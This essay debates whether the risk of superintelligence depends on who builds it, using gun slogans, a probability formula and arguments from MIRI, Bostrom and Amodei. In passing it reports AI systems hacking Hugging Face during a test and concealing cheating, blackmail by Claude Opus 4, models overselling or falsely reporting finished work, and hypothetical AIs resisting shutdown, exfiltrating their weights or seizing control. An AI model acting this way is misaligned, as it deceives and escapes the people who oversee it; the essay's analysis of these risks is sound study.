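# Does the danger of AI depend on who holds it?

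## The question, and four ways a technology causes harm

Artificial intelligence (AI) can cause harm through misuse, and it can also cause harm that nobody wanted. People who worry about the most powerful systems therefore disagree about how much the danger depends on the holder, meaning the person, company or state that builds, owns or operates the technology. Some argue that a dangerous AI is as dangerous in the hands of a law-abiding company as in those of a criminal. Others reply that the danger depends mostly on the intentions and care of whoever builds or uses it. A third group trusts nobody with it, including governments and approved companies. The dispute is sharpest over superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. It matters for law because a licensing system allows a technology to some holders and forbids it to the rest, which makes sense only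 if some holders are safer than others, whereas a ban treats them all alike.

### A gun slogan and its move to AI

Much of the argument comes from the American slogan "If guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns." Barry Popik, a collector of American sayings, traces its early history in *When guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns*. O'Toole (2013), in *Slogan*, reported the earliest known printing to a linguists' mailing list. It appeared in a sportsmen's column in a North Tonawanda, New York, newspaper on December 21, 1967. A reader had called to ask where to buy the bumper sticker, so the slogan was already in circulation. Two months later it appeared on a poster against mandatory gun registration in New York State, which would have listed guns without banning them. On the same mailing list, Lighter (2013), in *Slogan*, recalled that the phrase became popular after the assassinations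 of King and Kennedy in 1968, which prompted a campaign against cheap handguns.

An advertisement in a Portland newspaper that July printed the slogan directly below another one, "Guns don't kill people—people kill people." According to the line about people, the danger comes from the owner's decisions, and the gun adds little. The line about outlaws is a prediction that if guns are banned, honest people will give theirs up and criminals will keep theirs. A person can accept either idea without the other, but the case against gun control depends on both. If the danger does not come from bad owners in particular, leaving a technology to outlaws is no worse than leaving it to anybody else. The slogan about outlaws would therefore lose much of its force if AI were equally dangerous in all hands.

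The slogan passed from guns to software. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann gave away PGP, a program for encrypting email, because a bill before the US Senate included a request that manufacturers let the government read encrypted messages. He wrote in *Why I Wrote PGP*, an essay he dated 1991 and updated in 1999, "If privacy is outlawed, only outlaws will have privacy." The argument fits software better than it fits guns, because anyone can copy a program at almost no cost.

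In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported it. Within days, Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) predicted that a Western ban would push research to China, to North Korea or Iran, and to criminal groups working from leaked code. It concluded with an AI version of the slogan: "if ASI is outlawed, only outlaws will develop it" (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation for a permanent ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A week later, *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (Raus, 2026) made the same argument without the slogan: China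 and other rivals would not obey such rules, so a domestic ban would restrict only American developers.

In 1968, "outlaws" meant criminals who would defy a law that applied to them, but Raus means foreign governments. An American statute does not bind those governments, and they would break no law of their own by carrying on.

Gun writers have also taken up the comparison. *The Authoritarian Mind*, in Shooting News Weekly, compares bans on superintelligence to bans on guns that people can now print at home, and predicts that computing will become cheap enough for AI research in a basement. Wroe (2026), in *Spreading AI widely is right. Spreading it recklessly is a gamble*, used a related slogan, about the good guy with a gun who stops the bad guy, to mock the idea of giving everybody advanced AI and trusting the good to outshoot the bad. Knighton (2026), in *Anti-Gun Argument Used to Discourage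 Widespread AI Really Means Put AI Everywhere*, answered the next day that Americans often use guns in self-defense, and that Wroe's comparison was therefore a reason to put AI everywhere. By December, O'Malley (2026) had adapted the slogan for a headline, *Only a good guy with an AI can stop a bad guy*. None of this settles whether laws leave a technology to those who break them, which is a question about enforcement.

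### Dr. Evil at OpenAI's founding

The same disagreement surfaced when OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in December 2015. That month, the blogger Scott Alexander reproduced part of the journalist Steven Levy's interview with its co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). Altman expected the group's work to surpass human intelligence eventually, and said that it would be open for everyone to use instead of belonging to, say, Google. Levy then asked them, "If I’m Dr. Evil and I use it, won’t you be empowering me?"

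Musk called it an excellent question that the founders had debated quite a bit. Altman said that most humans are good and their collective force contains the bad ones, and that a great many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He was worried about a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, with nothing to counteract it.

Alexander objected to the terms of the conversation. He wrote that both sides kept talking about who would "use" a superhuman intelligence, "as if it were a microwave or something." If a Dr. Evil really could use one, he argued, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory," because anyone having usable control over the first superintelligence would be more than humanity had any right to expect.

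This is a little unfair to Altman, who had mentioned the possibility that the one powerful AI "goes off the rails" in the same sentence as the possibility that Dr. Evil gets it. But the objection does apply to his remedy. Many AIs can restrain a rogue one only if most of them do what their decent owners ask, and Alexander doubted that they would.

He proposed two other characters, Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could get out of control and destroy humanity, and will test his own for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral wishes nobody harm, but does not worry about this risk and wants to finish first. Skipping the tests is faster, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race, and if Dr. Good publishes his results, Dr. Amoral can download them and run the AI. Alexander still thought the holder mattered a great deal, but more because of their care and patience than their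 motives.

He also said what would change his mind. If AI improved slowly and people could easily control it, it would be right to worry about who controlled it, and OpenAI's plan would make the most sense. If AI improved very quickly but stayed well-behaved, "we actually do have to worry about Dr. Evil," and that would instead be the reason not to publish the research.

### What "good hands" can mean

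People on every side of this debate talk about good and bad hands, but they judge them by different standards. People who use the slogan ask whether the holder obeys the law. Altman asked whether the holder is good, and Alexander asked whether the holder is careful. People have one of these qualities without the others often enough that each needs its own word.

A malevolent holder wants to cause serious harm, or is willing to cause it for the sake of power. A responsible holder wants to avoid harm and puts real effort and care into avoiding it. A law-abiding holder obeys the rules in force, whatever its motives or competence. Dr. Amoral is law-abiding as long as no law requires the tests he skips. If Congress had outlawed strong encryption, a responsible person who kept encrypting letters to a friend would have been breaking the law. A state that builds AI to repress its own citizens may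 be law-abiding, because it writes its own laws.

People can also confuse the equal-risk claim, that a dangerous AI is equally dangerous whoever holds it, with a weaker view. On the weaker view, such an AI is too risky in anyone's hands, but may be riskier in some than in others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the risks of advanced AI, has come close to holding both. The Decoder quotes him calling OpenAI's management "noticeably worse than the pack" and some employees of its rival Anthropic noticeably better. "None of this makes a difference," he added, saying the law should treat them all the same way. He sees differences among the people but denies that they change the outcome. The case for a ban requires only the weaker view. Equal risk alone wouldn't justify one, because a technology could carry the same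 small risk whoever holds it.

"Dangerous" is also ambiguous, because it can describe how much harm something does when used, or also take into account how likely that use is. In his 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky remarks, while discussing the force that stands behind all law, that a bullet makes no smaller hole when the person firing it wears a tidy uniform. But the chance that the gun is fired depends on who holds it, and people usually include that chance when they talk about risk.

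### Four routes to harm

We can compare holders by the probability, R, that a technology in one holder's possession leads to a given level of harm, such as a catastrophe that kills many thousands of people, within a given period. The technology can lead to such harm in four ways.

**Misuse (m)** is harm that a person intends and uses the technology to cause. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) defines it more narrowly, as a user instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. That definition suits a company worried about its customers, but it excludes malevolent developers. The broader definition covers both users and developers. Misuse in this sense depends mostly on motives.

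**Accident (a)** is unintended harm from a holder's mistake or carelessness. Alexander's essay opens with a parable in which well-meaning elites, afraid that one nation will monopolize the atomic bomb, invent a version that anyone can make from the parts of a Model T car and send instructions to every household. Any bomb built incorrectly will blow up the hemisphere, and within a week somebody builds one incorrectly. Skill and caution lower a, but kind intentions don't. Accidents may be less of a danger in real AI work. Shah and colleagues think severe harm is much less likely from an AI system's honest mistakes than from misuse or misalignment, because testing and other ordinary safety engineering work well where there is no adversary.

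**Loss of control (c)** is a state in which no person can correct or stop an AI system that is doing harm. The usually suspected cause is misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of goals that its developers or users did not intend. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes this as a risk "irrespective of developer intentions." Misalignment does not always lead to loss of control, and a misaligned system that somebody switches off in time adds nothing to c. Raus mentions an OpenAI model that hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a machine-learning company, during a test in 2026. This was harm without a malevolent developer, but it was far from a catastrophe.

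This route has no real counterpart among weapons. A guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defense institute, calls a nuclear weapon "an instrument rather than an agent" because it cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down. The equal-risk claim sounds absurd for rifles because their c is zero. The gun-rights author in Shooting News Weekly concedes the difference. In her example, an AI told to make as many paper clips as possible might be a menace without being evil.

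**Leakage (t)** is the spread of a technology from its first holder to others by theft, copying, publication or sale. Alexander recalls that the United States, once the only nuclear power, let the Soviet Union steal its designs. An AI model is easier to steal than a bomb factory because it is a file of trained numbers, called weights. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can then download, run and alter these "open-weight" models. Wroe points out in Open Forum's reprint of *Balance of terror* that people who download the weights can also remove the safeguards.

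Leakage hurts nobody by itself, so t has to stand for the chance that the technology gets out and a later holder then causes a catastrophe with it. The same event can therefore count under different letters for different holders. When a customer turns a company's model into a weapon, the event counts as misuse for the customer and as leakage by sale for the company.

The holder avoids catastrophe only if all four routes fail to produce one. If the routes are independent, the chance of that is the product of the four separate chances of escape, and the risk is what remains:

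R = 1 − (1−m)(1−a)(1−c)(1−t)

Assuming that the routes are independent is convenient but strictly false. Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights, which would combine three of the routes in a single event. Grey and Segerie expect most real risks to be combinations. Misuse, for example, can corrupt a system's training and so produce misalignment, and they treat accidents as worsening every other risk. The formula also leaves out some harms entirely, because it adds up risk for one holder at a time. Shah and colleagues call these structural risks, which arise among many people, companies and AI systems with no single one at fault.

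### A worked example

Nobody has measured these probabilities for superintelligence, so the numbers below are invented to show how the formula behaves. In this example, a and t are zero. A malevolent holder has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe on purpose (m = 0.3), and a responsible holder has a 0.1% chance (m = 0.001), perhaps through one bad employee. Both holders have the same c, first high and then low.

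| | c = 0.5 | c = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Malevolent holder (m = 0.3) | 65% | 30% |
| Responsible holder (m = 0.001) | 50% | 0.2% |

For the malevolent holder in the first column, the risk is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. When AI is easy to control, the malevolent holder is about 150 times as dangerous as the responsible one, and safety depends almost entirely on keeping the technology away from such people. When control fails half the time, the malevolent holder is only 1.3 times as dangerous. The risks still differ by 15 percentage points, so the equal-risk claim is false, but the AI is too risky in any hands because few people would accept a 50% chance of catastrophe from anyone. The gap closes only as c approaches 1. At c = 0.9, the risks are 93% and 90%.

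Dropping the independence assumption changes these figures but does not invalidate them. With m at 0.3 and c at 0.5, the true risk could be anywhere from 50% to 80%. It would be 50% if every deliberate catastrophe would have happened through loss of control anyway, and 80% if the two never coincided.

Setting t at zero understates the responsible holder's risk. Suppose AI is easy to control, but thieves have a one-in-three chance of stealing the responsible holder's system and, once they had it, would pose the same 30% risk as the malevolent holder. Then t is about 0.1, and the responsible holder's risk rises from 0.2% to about 10%, without any ill will or loss of control on its part.

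The equal-risk claim depends partly on which route to harm dominates, but mostly on the assumption that c is the same for both holders. Dr. Good spends years testing because he believes it lowers c. If he is right, and testing brings his c down to 0.05 while a malevolent holder who does not test stays at 0.5, the risk is 5% with Dr. Good and 65% with the malevolent holder. The choice of holder then matters a great deal, even though loss of control is still the main danger with Dr. Good. If nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, his extra years of testing barely lower c, and it is high for everyone.

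## The case that it does not matter who builds it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think that anyone who builds a superintelligence with today's methods will almost certainly lose control of it. They argue this in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and on its website. In *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, on the website, they tell readers who want the "good guys" to keep the lead that it makes no difference whether the builders mean well or say they are being careful. MIRI's *The Problem* extends the claim to companies, armies, democracies and dictatorships.

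The two authors still rank developers, as Yudkowsky did when he compared OpenAI with Anthropic. Another page on the site, *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, names Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as probably the "least bad" head of a leading lab to consult, because he has kept his word to them.

### From training to disempowerment

Programmers create an AI system by writing a fairly small program that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system starts to talk like a person, as Yudkowsky explains in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. They do not write the system's behavior line by line, and nobody chooses the numbers or can tell from them what the system will do. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* compares the work to growing a plant, since a gardener can provide water, soil and sunlight without knowing much about DNA.

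Developers can score an AI's behavior during training but not its aims. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, also on the book's site, contrasts an AI set on being helpful with one whose stranger drives happen to produce helpful answers under ordinary conditions. Both would get the same scores, and their behavior would differ only when conditions changed or the second system became capable enough to have better options. MIRI's example is human evolution. Natural selection favored passing on genes, but people ended up with a taste for sugar and fat, which was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food.

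Researchers divide alignment, the problem of giving an AI the right goals, into two parts. Outer alignment means choosing a goal that would be safe to pursue, and inner alignment means getting any chosen goal into the system. MIRI considers inner alignment more fundamental. Without it, a malevolent builder who trains a superintelligence to make him emperor ends up with a system that pursues something else, and so does a builder with good intentions. In MIRI's view, either builder would be in the superintelligence's power rather than in control of it.

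MIRI argues that a system with the wrong goals would be deadly rather than merely useless. It uses "goal" to mean only that a system keeps steering toward some outcome, as the chess program Stockfish does, with or without feelings about it. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on, keeps its goal unchanged and controls more resources, so people who might switch it off or correct it are in the way. MIRI expects people to lose that contest. It imagines the system as at least equal to a nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as humans, and so do about two hundred years of thinking in a week. MIRI admits that experiments and construction would slow the system down, but doesn't expect the delay to save anyone. Nor would the system have to hate people to kill them, just as builders don't hate the crabgrass they clear from a construction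 site.

On this account, the maker's intentions can affect the outcome only through the goals that the AI ends up with. For a maker with intentions I, the chance of catastrophe is

P(catastrophe | I) = Σ P(catastrophe | G) × P(G | I)

where the sum runs over every set of goals G that the system might have. If training breaks the link between what makers want and what they get, P(G | I) is the same for every maker, and so is the chance of catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares put it less formally: "The AI’s preferences aren’t sneezed onto it by whoever’s standing closest."

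The risks can be nearly equal even if the choice of developer affects the system's goals. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a conscientious developer has a 1% chance of producing acceptable goals and a reckless one has a 0.1% chance. The conscientious developer is ten times as likely to succeed, but if unacceptable goals always end in catastrophe, the risks are 99% and 99.9%. This is the strongest form of the equal-risk claim because it allows developers to differ a good deal in character and skill. It does assume that the developer builds the system, when a developer could also decide not to.

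### Rules without a manual

Obeying the law would not help a developer much either. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI developers unfavorably with the operators of the Chernobyl reactor. By the site's account, the operators had a machine that physicists understood and careful safety manuals, and the catastrophe came from neglecting the manuals. Nobody could write such a manual for a superintelligence today, because nobody understands the inside of these systems well enough to know what would make them go wrong.

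A legislature could still require tests, audits and a license, but complying with them would make an honest company safer only if the people who wrote the rules knew what safe practice was. Otherwise the license would show only that the company had followed someone's guess about what would help. This is a serious objection to licensing superintelligence now, though it applies only to rules about how to build it. A company can follow a rule against building superintelligence without understanding alignment, and if it does, it poses no risk of this kind.

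One compromise would be to ban the work everywhere except at a single international institute staffed by the best people. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely* rejects this because a team of alchemists cannot turn lead into gold any better than one alchemist can. The analogy may be a larger concession than was intended, since alchemists failed because they knew no nuclear physics, and physicists have since made gold from other elements in particle accelerators. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity should build smarter-than-human AI eventually, so their claim is about the present state of knowledge and could stop being true.

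They also doubt that such an institute would stop when it should. The Chernobyl operators ran their fatal safety test in 1986 after three earlier attempts, in 1982, 1984 and 1985. About three months earlier, NASA had launched the space shuttle Challenger after three postponements in quick succession. In both cases another delay would have been embarrassing, and they suggest, half joking, that three delays are the human limit. Two disasters chosen because they ended badly can't establish such a limit, and the authors say they are less sure about institutions than about AI. The cases do show that approved bodies with safety procedures can persuade themselves to go ahead.

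### A law for every country

Yudkowsky concludes in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that a ban on superintelligence has to work everywhere or it accomplishes nothing. In his view, how a product should be regulated depends on whom it can kill. If it endangers only customers who know the risk, he would normally leave the decision to them and the company. If it endangers bystanders, as cigarette smoke does, cities and countries can try out different laws. A superintelligence could kill people on the other side of the planet, so it has to be handled by treaty.

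When the backers of a proposed national ban on new data centers asked for his opinion, he told them that a superintelligence could kill them "just as easily from a datacenter in another country." They later added a ban on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules. If data centers were legal only in Iceland, he writes, companies could develop the fatal system there. He argues that stopping a single company would not help either. Hassabis would lose his job if he tried to shut down Google DeepMind, and if a company collapsed, its rivals would buy its chips. In his view, halting 5% of AI research would only delay everyone's death slightly.

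His proposed treaty would gather the specialized chips into a limited number of data centers under international supervision. If a state built a secret data center and diplomacy failed, the other states would have to be willing to destroy it with conventional weapons. Governments might need such a treaty even if they could not enforce it.

The argument for a universal law holds even if some developers are safer than others. Suppose ten developers each build a superintelligence, and each is careful enough to hold the risk of catastrophe to 5%. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If one of the ten is reckless, the chance is higher. Because one failure is enough to kill everybody, a country that exempts its own careful companies is risking everyone's lives.

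### Technologies that need no villain

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks when an invention would destroy the civilization that made it. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white or gray, and a black one would be a technology that brings devastation by default. He leaves open whether the urn contains any black balls.

The danger of what Bostrom calls a type-1 technology comes from a malicious few. His example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Nearly everyone would refrain, but some people would destroy a city out of hatred, delusion or curiosity. The risk therefore grows with the number of holders. If one person in a million would use such a weapon and a thousand people have it, the chance that somebody uses it is about 0.1%. If a million people have it, the chance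 is 63%. Governments can therefore greatly reduce the risk by keeping the technology from most people and screening the rest. Bostrom suggests, for instance, leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers instead of letting anyone buy a machine. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making mass destruction so easy.

A type-0 technology carries a hidden risk, and discovering the technology leads by default to devastation that nobody intended. Bostrom describes it as the limiting case of type-1, in which no ill-intentioned people are required. Normally responsible people give the technology ordinary scrutiny, decide to use it and turn out to be wrong.

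The bomb itself once looked like it might be such a technology. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American project, realized that a nuclear explosion would produce temperatures never before seen on Earth, and wondered whether it might start a fusion reaction that would spread through the air or the oceans. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, told his superior and ordered calculations, which indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite. The first test, in July 1945, confirmed this. The report Oppenheimer commissioned, which Bostrom dates to 1946, still called further work on the question "highly desirable."

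If an atomic bomb could have ignited the atmosphere, the first test would have killed everyone whether American, Soviet or German physicists had run it, so even a malevolent government had something to fear. An account by Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, suggests that the physicist Werner Heisenberg discussed a runaway reaction with Hitler, and that this may have dampened Hitler's enthusiasm for the bomb.

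Good intentions and expert calculation might not have prevented a nuclear catastrophe. In 1954 American scientists predicted that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would yield about 6 megatons, and 8 at most. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Bostrom considers it lucky that they made their mistake in that calculation and not in the one about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. He calls the alternative history "Castle Bravissimo."

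Oppenheimer's caution could not change whether the air would burn, but the holder still mattered because that caution could have prevented the test if the calculations had come out differently. Bostrom considers a case in which they had shown a 1% chance of ignition and ten more years of study could have settled the matter. The Americans would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not let a 1% risk stop him. Bostrom therefore thinks the example fits type-0 imperfectly and belongs partly to type-2a, in which powerful actors have incentives to do something that could devastate civilization.

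He also puts a race to superintelligence in that group. The leading developer may have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and giving up the lead to somebody who will take greater risks. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares in that nobody needs to be malicious, but it also supports their critics, because the leader faces this choice only because some developers would take more risks than others.

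Another weakness in the atmosphere comparison is that no engineer could have made the air less flammable, whereas developers can at least hope to make an AI safer by learning more about it. Physicists in the 1940s could also calculate whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but nobody has an equation for whether a superintelligence would turn on its makers. So no company can show that its own superintelligence would be safe, and nobody can derive a probability of disaster near 100%.

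### What the argument depends on

People inside the companies agree with more of this than an outsider might expect. Anthropic has long presented itself as the more responsible and safety-minded of the leading AI developers (Fortune, 2026). But Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote in September 2026 that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), while MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments step in soon.

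Hubinger and MIRI agree that nobody has a solution today. They disagree about how likely the world is to avoid catastrophe anyway, which matters because the equal-risk claim is roughly true only if even careful developers would almost always fail. All the evidence so far on whether care lowers the risk by much comes from weaker systems.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that evidence from weaker systems cannot settle the question. Engineers usually learn from failures, but the first failure with a superintelligence may be the last. MIRI adds that giving a person power in a board game, while they know others are watching, would not reveal whether they would abuse great power. This is a good reason to distrust any developer's assurances, but it does not show that every developer is equally likely to fail, because one who understands the problem might stop and study it while another pressed on. Yudkowsky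 and Soares answer that stopping protects nobody if another company then builds the system. That is true, but it is an argument about the number of competitors and does not show that a cautious developer is as dangerous as a reckless one.

Their argument is also about superintelligence and does not carry over to the models people use now. Yudkowsky grants in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that current AIs "are not deadly on that scale," and his own example shows that it matters who holds them. He writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could have taken down the American power grid if somebody had misused it or if it had run loose, and he notes that Anthropic seems to be "trying to be well-behaved about it."

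The good behavior of present models does not reassure him or Soares. These models understand what people mean by an instruction, which once looked like the hard part, but MIRI answers that a system can pass an ethics test without having the values being tested. The book's site also points to edge cases, such as Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes more ordinary failings: models oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not. Many employees of AI companies still think the models are well aligned. It is somewhat unfair to count a model's bad behavior as evidence of hidden goals while dismissing its good behavior as superficial, although people judge an employee they suspect of stealing in the same way.

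The case for a ban does not depend on winning any of these arguments. A 1% chance of killing everyone alive amounts to an expected 80 million deaths, and most people would refuse that gamble whoever proposed it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio makes a similar case in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024). He argues that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence behave as its developers intend, and that the stakes call for strong evidence before anyone goes ahead, though he does not claim that disaster is nearly certain. He doubts that an owner's goodwill would be enough to make an AI behave morally, which is also an objection to Altman's hope that many AIs with good owners would restrain the bad ones. Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, Bengio worries almost as much about what people would do with a superintelligence they could control, and he wants safeguards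 to prevent any person, company or government from abusing it.

Yudkowsky and Soares insist on the stronger claim because it answers an argument for racing that the weaker one does not. As an essay in TIME explained in 2023, some people fear that if a safer lab pauses, a more reckless one will decide everybody's future. Suppose that the safer lab's AI carries a 5% risk and the reckless lab's a 50% risk. Both risks are intolerable, and a ban on both would be best. But if there will be no ban and somebody will build the AI regardless, a person who accepts those numbers has a reason to help the safer lab win. If the risks are 99% and 99.9%, that reason almost disappears. Somebody who thinks the true figures are closer to 5% and 50% can still object that a race uses up the time the safer lab would need to reduce its risk to 5%.

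## The case that the holder decides the risk

Anyone who thinks the risk is near 5% with a careful developer and 50% with a reckless one has good reason to care who builds the most powerful AI. But people hold this concern for incompatible reasons. Some think AI does what people tell it, so the danger comes from people. Others think AI can go wrong by itself, and that a careful builder can make this unlikely. Many politicians and company heads also argue that the wrong country or a terrorist group must not get it first, which is consistent with either view.

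### AI as a tool

Gyges (2026) argues in *AI Isn't That Dangerous* that AI itself is not much of a threat, because people can turn it off and it needs electricity, hardware and maintenance from humans around the clock. It also follows instructions, because developers trained it to. This once looked like a hard problem, but Gyges thinks the work on it succeeded, and that smarter models are now better at working out what a person wants. Gyges attributes the "rogue" systems in the headlines to people who forgot to turn them off or were not watching them, and recommends the kind of supervision that airlines, pharmacists and banks already have.

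Gyges does worry about the AI companies, which are rich and have the government as an important customer. Listening to every phone call used to require a person for each call, and AI can now do most of that work cheaply. In the formula for R, Gyges sets loss of control to zero and treats accidents as manageable, which leaves misuse as the concern.

The point about switching AI off holds for a model in its owner's data center. Gyges grants that an AI able to get its own power, parts and guarded warehouse would be worrying, but thinks we are nowhere close to one. But an AI that spread through other people's computers would need none of these, since its victims would supply the machines and electricity, and somebody would have to find it before switching it off. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, raises a similar worry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that within six to twelve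 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines.

The journalist Carl Franzen shares Gyges's fear of people but starts from almost the opposite premise. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) argues that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value its existence. If he is wrong, he says, people could fight back, partly with equally powerful AIs. He thinks it is much more likely that people will train AI to harm other people and send it out to do so.

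Gyges thinks AI is safe because it has no aims beyond its instructions, whereas Franzen expects the most powerful AI to have good aims of its own. MIRI's objection that a system can understand human values without sharing them applies directly to Franzen's view. His view also has the odd implication that the worst kinds of misuse should become less likely as AI grows more powerful, because an AI that valued humanity enough to spare it should also refuse to destroy it for an owner.

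A November 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal, by two longtime critics of environmental alarm about technology, describes AI as a set of powerful tools that governments, criminals and others can use for bad ends. It calls misalignment an "incoherent" concept because people apply the term both to a model that follows an instruction to make a bioweapon and to one that ignores an instruction and hacks a website to find an answer. People also disagree about what AI should be aligned with. Even a rule against killing would conflict with the work of armies that are building AI weapons to kill.

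This complaint about loose usage is fair, but distinguishing misuse from misalignment resolves most of it. The bioweapon is a case of misuse, and the hacked website is a case of misalignment. People who disagree about what AI ought to do can still agree that it has done something none of them wanted.

The essay itself describes such a case. In its account of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents violated their instructions and covered up their cheating, because training had rewarded cheating that went undetected. They could have done this without a will of their own, and the essay finds little evidence that they had one. Gyges reads the incident more gently, as "a reasonable mistake" by agents that had orders to hack and hacked the wrong things. Even on that reading, the agents picked their own targets, so they were not quite doing what they were told.

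Breakthrough Journal also points out that OpenAI had deliberately disabled safeguards it uses in its commercial products, and that every well-known incident involved models under test. This is a good argument that the holder matters, but it is about how careful the holder is and doesn't assume that OpenAI meant any harm. That makes it closer to Amodei's position than to Gyges's.

### How common the tool argument is

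*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) examines what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview show, said about AI risk. The revised study covers 493 episodes from April 2018 to March 2026. The researchers used language models to break each guest's case into a chain of premises leading to a conclusion. Two people checked 200 of the chains, and neither had reservations about 196 of them.

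Eight speakers argued, in eight chains, that the risk is human misuse and not AI acting for itself. This argument supported roughly one in eleven of the 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk that the study found. Ten speakers said there was no credible near-term path to superintelligence, and four made a version of Franzen's argument that real intelligence rules out single-minded destructive goals.

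Pessimists also feared human misuse. Three of them warned that AI would let malevolent people cause a catastrophe, and seven that a few organizations or states would use it to control everyone else. Truong and colleagues therefore describe the worry about human actors as partly shared. The two sides disagree about whether misuse replaces the danger from autonomous systems or adds to it. The podcast guests are not a representative sample, but they include many of the best-known people in the debate.

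The study also traced each disagreement about existential risk to its starting premises. About two-thirds of these were claims about causes or forecasts, and only 11% were judgments about what is good or bad. An earlier version of the paper listed whether the risk comes from misuse or from advanced AI itself among the questions that evidence could do little to settle. That seems too pessimistic. The tool argument would become hard to maintain if AI systems repeatedly pursued goals that nobody had given them, under ordinary conditions and with their safeguards on. It would gain support if increasingly capable systems reliably did as they were told for years.

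### Whether tools are neutral

The tool argument descends from a thesis in the philosophy of technology that tools are morally neutral and only people's uses of them are good or bad. Joseph Pitt defended the thesis in a 2014 essay named after the gun slogan, *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill*. Pitt takes values to be things that people endorse and that move them to act. An artifact cannot endorse anything, and someone who inspects a bridge will find steel and concrete but no values. The bridge's designers had values, but a large project involves so many people and decisions that it would be hard to say whose values the finished product contained, and Pitt thinks it clearer to talk about the people.

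Langdon Winner argued the other side in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). One of his examples is a mechanical tomato harvester that researchers at the University of California developed. It was expensive and made sense only on large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Winner did not think anybody had plotted against the small growers. He also argued that the atomic bomb is so deadly that any society that keeps one needs a strict chain of command to control it, whatever its politics.

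Pitt and Winner could both be right about the harvester. A machine can have no values and still produce much the same result whoever buys it, and only the result matters for risk. A leaking gas heater, for example, has no values, but it will poison a family whether they are kind or cruel.

The neutrality thesis is better suited to assigning blame than to predicting harm. After an AI system does damage, it may be sensible to hold its developer responsible and to treat the system as a product. But that does not mean anyone could have predicted the damage from the developer's intentions. With a rifle, the intentions of the person responsible predict the harm fairly well, because a rifle does not choose what to shoot at. Intentions stop being a reliable guide when a system selects its own methods, including ones its users have forbidden.

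### Careful builders

Amodei accepts that AI can go wrong without anybody wanting it to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it," and on the societies that govern it. He recalls disagreeing with people who imagined that building AI was like rolling "grim cosmic dice," with a fixed chance of disaster, because he thought builders could change the odds.

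Amodei applies this to both misuse and loss of control. Whether a customer can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tested them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trained it, how well anyone can look inside it to see what it is doing, and whether the developer is willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. Well-built AI could also help defend against AI that other people build carelessly or use maliciously. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, though never zero.

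His ideal builder resembles Scott Alexander's Dr. Good. In the formula, effort reduces both m and c. Yudkowsky and Soares would agree that effort reduces m, at least for present models, but not that it reduces c for a superintelligence.

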